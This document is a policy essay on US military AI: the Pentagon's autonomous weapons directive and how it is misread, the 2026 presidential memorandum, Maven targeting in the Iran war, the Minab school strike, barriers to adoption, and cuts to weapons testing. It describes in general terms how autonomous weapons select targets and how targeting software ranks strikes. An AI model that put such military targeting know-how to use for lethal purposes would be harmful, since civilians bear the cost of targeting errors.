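
Horowitz argues that much of the trouble comes from people who misunderstand the directive. He describes three beliefs, all of them wrong.

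The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban any type of weapon. An autonomous weapon that could not comply with the law of war would fail its legal review, but so would any other American weapon. The directive has been misread as a ban. According to Kahn, Human Rights Watch described the 2012 version as a moratorium, and some leaders inside the department treated the extra review it requires as a barrier to developing such weapons at all.

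Another misconception is that the directive requires a human in the loop. That phrase appears in neither version, but *New US policy*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, described the 2012 version as requiring a human in the loop. Army officers made the same mistake. Allen quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, as saying in 2021 that his side lacked the authority to take a human out of the loop. In fact, defending a base against a mass of drones is one of the uses that don't need senior review.

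The third belief is that the directive restricts research, prototypes and experiments. The definitions in the 2023 text support Horowitz's view that it does not. Fielding means operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments", and the development review comes only after the early technical work.

Horowitz thinks these beliefs are holding back American autonomous weapons. Pelini's remark makes that plausible, but Horowitz doesn't name a program that stalled because of them. If he is right, "A Force for the Future" correctly warned about moving too slowly, but the fix would be unusually easy, since the Pentagon would only need to explain the rules it already has.

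Horowitz uses the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected American warships since 1980, to show what human judgment means without a human in the loop. Normally a sailor controls the gun. If more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track, the sailor switches it to an automatic mode, in which it selects threats and fires at them by itself. The commander exercises judgment in deciding to allow this, and the sailor does so in deciding to switch modes. Because the Phalanx is defensive, it needs no senior review.

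His next case is a future air-to-air missile. A commander authorizes the use of force, and an operator launches the missile into an area where jamming has cut all communications, so nobody can call it back. The missile then turns on its seeker, uses image-recognition software to look for a target and flies at it. Horowitz points out that existing radar-guided missiles work in much the same way, with a less sophisticated seeker.

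The comparison is fair, but it omits a distinction in the directive. A homing missile counts as semi-autonomous if the operator chose the target and launched the missile so that it would probably detect nothing else. A physically identical missile needs both senior reviews if the operator sends it toward an area to destroy any enemy fighter it finds, because the missile then selects the target.

Horowitz then considers a harder case, an uncrewed aircraft with permission to find and shoot down enemy bombers. A commander still authorizes the mission, but that decision covers a series of attacks the commander hasn't seen, and much can change before they happen. Horowitz considers an autonomous tank harder still, because it would meet many more situations on the ground.

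### How much judgment is appropriate?

The July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* objects that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, since the right level depends on the circumstances. That is a reasonable defense, because a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea needs less supervision than one that shoots at vehicles in a town.

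The article's main example is harder to defend. Reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The question is whether the drones may then hunt them down one by one.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank. This distinction is hard to maintain once the tanks move, because a drone's camera may be unable to distinguish a tank in the selected formation from another of the same model. At 30 kilometers an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometers in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometers. A drone that searches such an area for anything that looks like a tank is in effect selecting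 its own targets, even if the original tanks still count as selected wherever they go.

The directive requires a weapon to break off its attack or ask an operator if it can't finish within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If its communications are jammed, it can't ask, so it would have to break off. But a scattered tank may still be within the time and area limits, and the directive doesn't settle what the weapon should do in that case.

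This gap is more serious than the vagueness about judgment, because the definition of a target group also determines whether senior officials must review the weapon. If the term is read broadly, the swarm counts as semi-autonomous and doesn't need the reviews, so anyone who wants to field it quickly has a reason to prefer that reading.

### The rules in 2026

These definitions reached a wider public in February 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute over several matters, including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Just Security cites the dispute as a reason to define the terms better. The directive's glossary has no entry for "fully autonomous". The term covers the Phalanx in automatic mode if it means any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself, but not if it means a weapon that nobody can stop. A model like Claude might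 also be used in planning software that is not a weapon, in which case the directive wouldn't apply to it.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the secretary of defense until September 3 to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum says earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy", but it also requires testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. It doesn't name Anthropic, but it requires that no company be able to block or disable AI that the armed forces depend on, which would make it difficult for a supplier to enforce its own limits.

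The Pentagon does not seem to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though it may have finished one. Other plans have moved faster. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new headquarters for drones and robots to begin operating by October 1, 2027.

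Researchers disagree about what a revision should do. Just Security calls for clearer definitions, especially of "target group". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a wider scope that includes the software that assigns targets to drones, on the grounds that this software will increasingly choose what to strike. Ukraine's experience supports the wider scope, since much of the AI there runs in command posts. A wider scope would require more reviews, at a time when the White House wants fewer obstacles.

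Congress may settle part of this. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the draft, human judgment would also require that operators be able to supervise a system and intervene or stop it, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. Read literally, the draft would rule out Horowitz's missile, because nobody can stop it after launch.

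The draft would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon and set up a database of failures and near misses. The database would contain evidence relevant to the essay's warning about deadly accidents, which outsiders can hardly test while the record isn't public. The draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The committee's approval did not make any of this law.

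Abroad, the United States has promoted similar principles through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a document it launched in February 2023 that is not legally binding. Horowitz sees the declaration and the directive as models for countries writing their own policies. By February 2026, he and Kahn seemed less hopeful about international cooperation, judging by the title of their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, "Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation".

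## How fast the US military has adopted AI, and how safely

By late 2026 the US military had adopted AI quickly in its command posts and slowly in its weapons. Targeting software helped plan an air campaign against Iran, but the best-known program for cheap autonomous drones had missed its goal. "A Force for the Future" warned against moving too slowly or too fast, and the United States seems to have made both mistakes to some degree.

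### Four attempts to speed up

The Chief Digital and AI Office began work in 2022 to turn stalled prototypes into tools the armed forces use. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, credit it with producing a basic working version of a command-and-control program in 18 months and deploying it worldwide six months later. Radha Iyengar Plumb used to run the office, so this assessment is not independent. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office from its top leadership to its research department.

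When the Pentagon announced Replicator in 2023, it promised "multiple thousands" of cheap, expendable autonomous systems by August 2025. Steckler (2026), who doubts a rapid transformation, reports in the Carnegie study *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that the program had delivered only hundreds by then. Most were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost about $100,000 each. The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025), and the public figure comes from very few people. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) attributes it to one former official. T.S. Allen, who directed the program's first phase, also spoke of "hundreds", but said at a Brookings event that thousands more were on contract (DefenseScoop, 2025). Replicator may therefore have been late rather than a complete failure.

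On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). He ordered seven projects, ranging from drone swarms to AI agents for battle management, and wanted first demonstrations within six months. He also told the department to have the newest frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI, ready for use within 30 days of their public release. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law.

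One of the seven projects, GenAI.mil, had already launched in December 2025 to offer chatbots to 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. But Kane and Chaudhry report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the demonstrations and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August.

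Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, and would bring scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. It is due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027. So far it has an approved mission and a timetable, according to Vincent, and the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by January 7. Congress must authorize a new combatant command, though the command's planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress passed no law.

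### Targeting software in the war with Iran

The American campaign against Iran began on February 28, 2026. Its main targeting software was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture. Commanders can ask for a type of target, such as missile batteries, and get a list ranked by importance. Maven then suggests which unit should attack, from which direction and with what munition. After the strike, it can process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Officers are supposed to review every target, so Maven is a decision-support system.

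The software generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says Maven supported almost all the strikes, but it cites a Reuters report from March 20, when the campaign was about three weeks old, so the exact share is uncertain.

Steckler reports that, according to an official at the agency that runs much of Maven, image recognition raised the number of targets Maven could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's model Claude raised it to 5,000. The campaign struck about 340 targets a day on average. At 5,000 a day, Maven could have processed all the campaign's targets in under three days, so finding targets probably no longer limited the pace of strikes. Steckler adds that faster strikes brought no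 strategic success and did not fundamentally change how America fights.

There is much less evidence about accuracy. In 2024 tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether the gap has narrowed. The software may be much better now, because those tests came before the Iran war and many improvements in AI.

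Human review could catch the errors if reviewers have time. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, so fifty reviewers working around the clock could spend 72 minutes on each. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would leave the same fifty people three minutes for each. The number of reviewers in the Iran campaign doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how much time they had per target.

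### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Estimates of the dead range from 156 to more than 175, most of them children. An unnamed American official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. The military opened a formal investigation. By early July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released formal findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). Two weeks later CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) cited three sources who said that leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike.

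Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the strike on the school. The building had once been part of an Iranian military base. An American analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note was missed and the relevant systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that satellite images also showed new walls and a separate entrance.

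Whether AI contributed is disputed. Klare reports a preliminary finding that the school was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He also cites officials who told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. As of August, Kane and Chaudhry thought the evidence pointed to wider failures in the targeting system rather than an isolated AI error. Much of this information comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect the software or the people who used it.

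Maven is meant to bring scattered information together, but here the crucial information seems to have stayed in a separate system, so the choice between human error and AI error is too simple. Testing the whole process with some deliberately outdated records might reveal that problem, while testing only whether the software recognizes buildings would not. The deaths are established, and American responsibility very nearly so, but nobody has shown that fielding an AI system too soon caused them.

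### Why adoption is slow

Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said the department historically under-deployed AI. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the reasons into eight groups. He uses autonomous drones as his example because they are among the hardest systems to adopt.

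| Barrier | Example from Steckler |
|---|---|
| Technical | The best object-detection models perform about 30 percent worse on small onboard computers than in the lab |
| Cultural | The Army spent more than a decade pairing Apache helicopters with an aging drone that units left behind when they deployed |
| Bureaucratic | Replicator had no budget of its own and had to use the services' existing contracts |
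| Political | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone |
| Industrial | One manufacturer says limits on Chinese parts make American drones 100 times more expensive to build |
| Testing | The Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013 but waited until 2019 for clearance to operate |
| Integration | A warship captain delayed an AI update during fighting in 2024 because of doubts about using it in combat |
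| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s waited up to an hour for permission to fire |

Steckler expects a major war to reduce most of these barriers, but not to create missing factories or a supply of non-Chinese parts. Even now, adoption can be fast. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a contract in summer 2025 to build LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

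Plumb and Horowitz wrote in August 2025 that the Pentagon was caught in a "scaling trap", in which pilot projects produce impressive results but never spread. They feared that moving the AI office into the research department would give the military the impression that AI was still an experiment. Neither is a neutral judge, but later evidence supports their view. Kane and Chaudhry write that certifying software as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. No Pentagon decision-maker surveyed in mid-2026 reported a wait of under six months.

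Much of the delay therefore comes during implementation, the stage at which the essay recommended thoroughness. Many of the delays do nothing for safety, so speed and thoroughness conflict less than they seem to. One military service may repeat a security review that another has already done, and two separate offices managed the purchase of Replicator's Switchblades. The Pentagon could remove such delays and still test what the software does.

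### Recruiting, training and deployment

The essay's broadest prediction was that AI would also shape how armies recruit, train and deploy. Recruiting has changed more in policy than in practice. The January strategy required all parts of the Pentagon to submit hiring plans for AI specialists within 60 days and to use special pay. The Army has created career paths for AI officers and robotics technicians, but Steckler expects the officer path to produce too few people because it requires graduate education. An earlier Army program for AI scholars left participants with worse promotion prospects than the Army as a whole. Horowitz expected armies to change whom they promote, but that doesn't seem to have happened much so far.

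Training has changed more, though much of the change is due to drones rather than AI. The Army started a three-week course on small drones in 2025, and the Marine Corps has six courses lasting two to 15 days. Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Better autonomy could shorten that time, but soldiers would still have to learn when to distrust the software.

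The evidence is strongest for deployment, if that includes assigning forces to missions. Maven recommended which units should strike which targets in Iran. The Air Force also uses AI to predict when some aircraft will need maintenance, as Plumb and Horowitz note, which affects how many can fly. The prediction holds for deployment, partly for training, and only weakly for recruiting.

### The comparison with China

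Whether the US military is adopting AI too slowly, as the essay warns, depends on what its rivals do. Plumb and Horowitz say that Chinese adoption is accelerating, but they give no figures for systems in service. Steckler offers better evidence on industry. Chinese companies make 90 percent of the commercial drones sold in the United States and over 80 percent of those sold worldwide. They also supply batteries and rare earth minerals that American manufacturers need, although the United States and its allies still lead in the advanced chips that run AI on drones. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

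None of this shows how many AI systems the Chinese military has fielded or how well they work. Factories that can build millions of commercial drones would matter in a long war, but a military also needs trained units with reliable software. The United States could well be ahead on targeting software, since it has used AI targeting in a large campaign and China has had no comparable test in combat. China can produce more cheap drones, but it is much harder to tell whether its army has made use of that capacity.

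There is good evidence that the United States has been slow to adopt autonomous drones, but not that China has overtaken it. A fair comparison would require knowing how many systems each country has fielded, their error rates, and how often troops train with them. China publishes little of this, and the United States keeps even Replicator's total secret.

### Cuts to testing

The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees combat testing of major weapons. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that a review had found redundant work that no law required. He expected to save more than $300 million a year and let the office request contractors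 again after 60 days.

The size of the testing office's staff cut depends on which starting count is used. Military Times (2025) counted 94 staff before the cut, 82 of them civilians. A June 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, counted 126 authorized civilian positions, some of which were probably vacant. Members of Congress quoted the audit in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The testing office's oversight list fell from 265 programs to 173, but programs per authorized civilian post still rose from about two to almost six. Some of the remaining staff had to cover kinds of warfare they didn't know well. The auditors concluded that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

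The audit covers all weapons, not just AI. The office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programs on a faster purchasing route, and the auditors worried that the services might be using rapid prototyping to avoid realistic tests. Kane and Chaudhry say the unit that was building the Pentagon's AI testing processes has also lost staff.

Work to protect civilians has shrunk too. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that in 2025 the administration ended a 2022 program that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm. Such mapping is relevant to Minab, but nobody can know whether the program would have saved the school. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) found that the Pentagon had also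 scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining civilian protection work.

In *The Business of Military AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh and Ayoub (2026) argue that secrecy makes all this worse. Congress and the public often can't find out which systems the Pentagon uses or how well they work, and companies that sell AI help shape the rules for testing it. In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, published in the magazine Inkstick, Abou-Elias and Hartung object that the January strategy measures success by speed of adoption rather than reliability. They are mostly right. Hegseth did ask for measures of "mission impact" and quick feedback from operators, but he set no limit on errors.

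Hegseth replies that delay is also dangerous. In a speech quoted by Air University, he called barriers in testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". According to Steckler, years of delay in supplying mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq and Afghanistan led to hundreds of American deaths, but the Army's rush to field the M-16 in Vietnam left marines with a rifle that often failed.

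### Does the policy still require care at implementation?

Fielding cheap drones quickly can be reasonable. Ukraine approves some in two weeks, and one soldier told Steckler that his side stops using whatever fails. That works when a failure mostly harms the user, but not for targeting software, because the people in a wrongly chosen building suffer the harm.

Current policy no longer ensures the care that "A Force for the Future" asked for with this kind of software. In his strategy, Hegseth states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably an AI system does what people intend. "A Force for the Future" ranked the two risks the same way for experiments, but Hegseth applied the ranking to fielding as well, and listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate.

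The 30-day rule could leave too little time to show that a system rarely makes mistakes. If a system makes no mistakes in independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. Showing that the tank-finding software mistakes fewer than one truck in 100 for a tank would take about 300 trials without an error. Showing that it mistakes fewer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000, or 1,000 a day for 30 days. A computer could run that many on recorded images, but soldiers couldn't in realistic exercises. Testers could start earlier if companies shared models before release, but the next model might arrive before they finished.

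Autonomous weapons still have stronger safeguards on paper, because Directive 3000.09 requires review by senior officials. But the directive is policy, not law, so the Barrier Removal Board's power to waive non-statutory requirements, read literally, could extend to those reviews. There is no public sign that the board has used it that way.

Trump's June memorandum named no office to check that military AI is reliable and provided no money for the work, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Congress had authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee military AI. By mid-August 2026 the deadlines for all three had passed, and the Pentagon had set up none of them.
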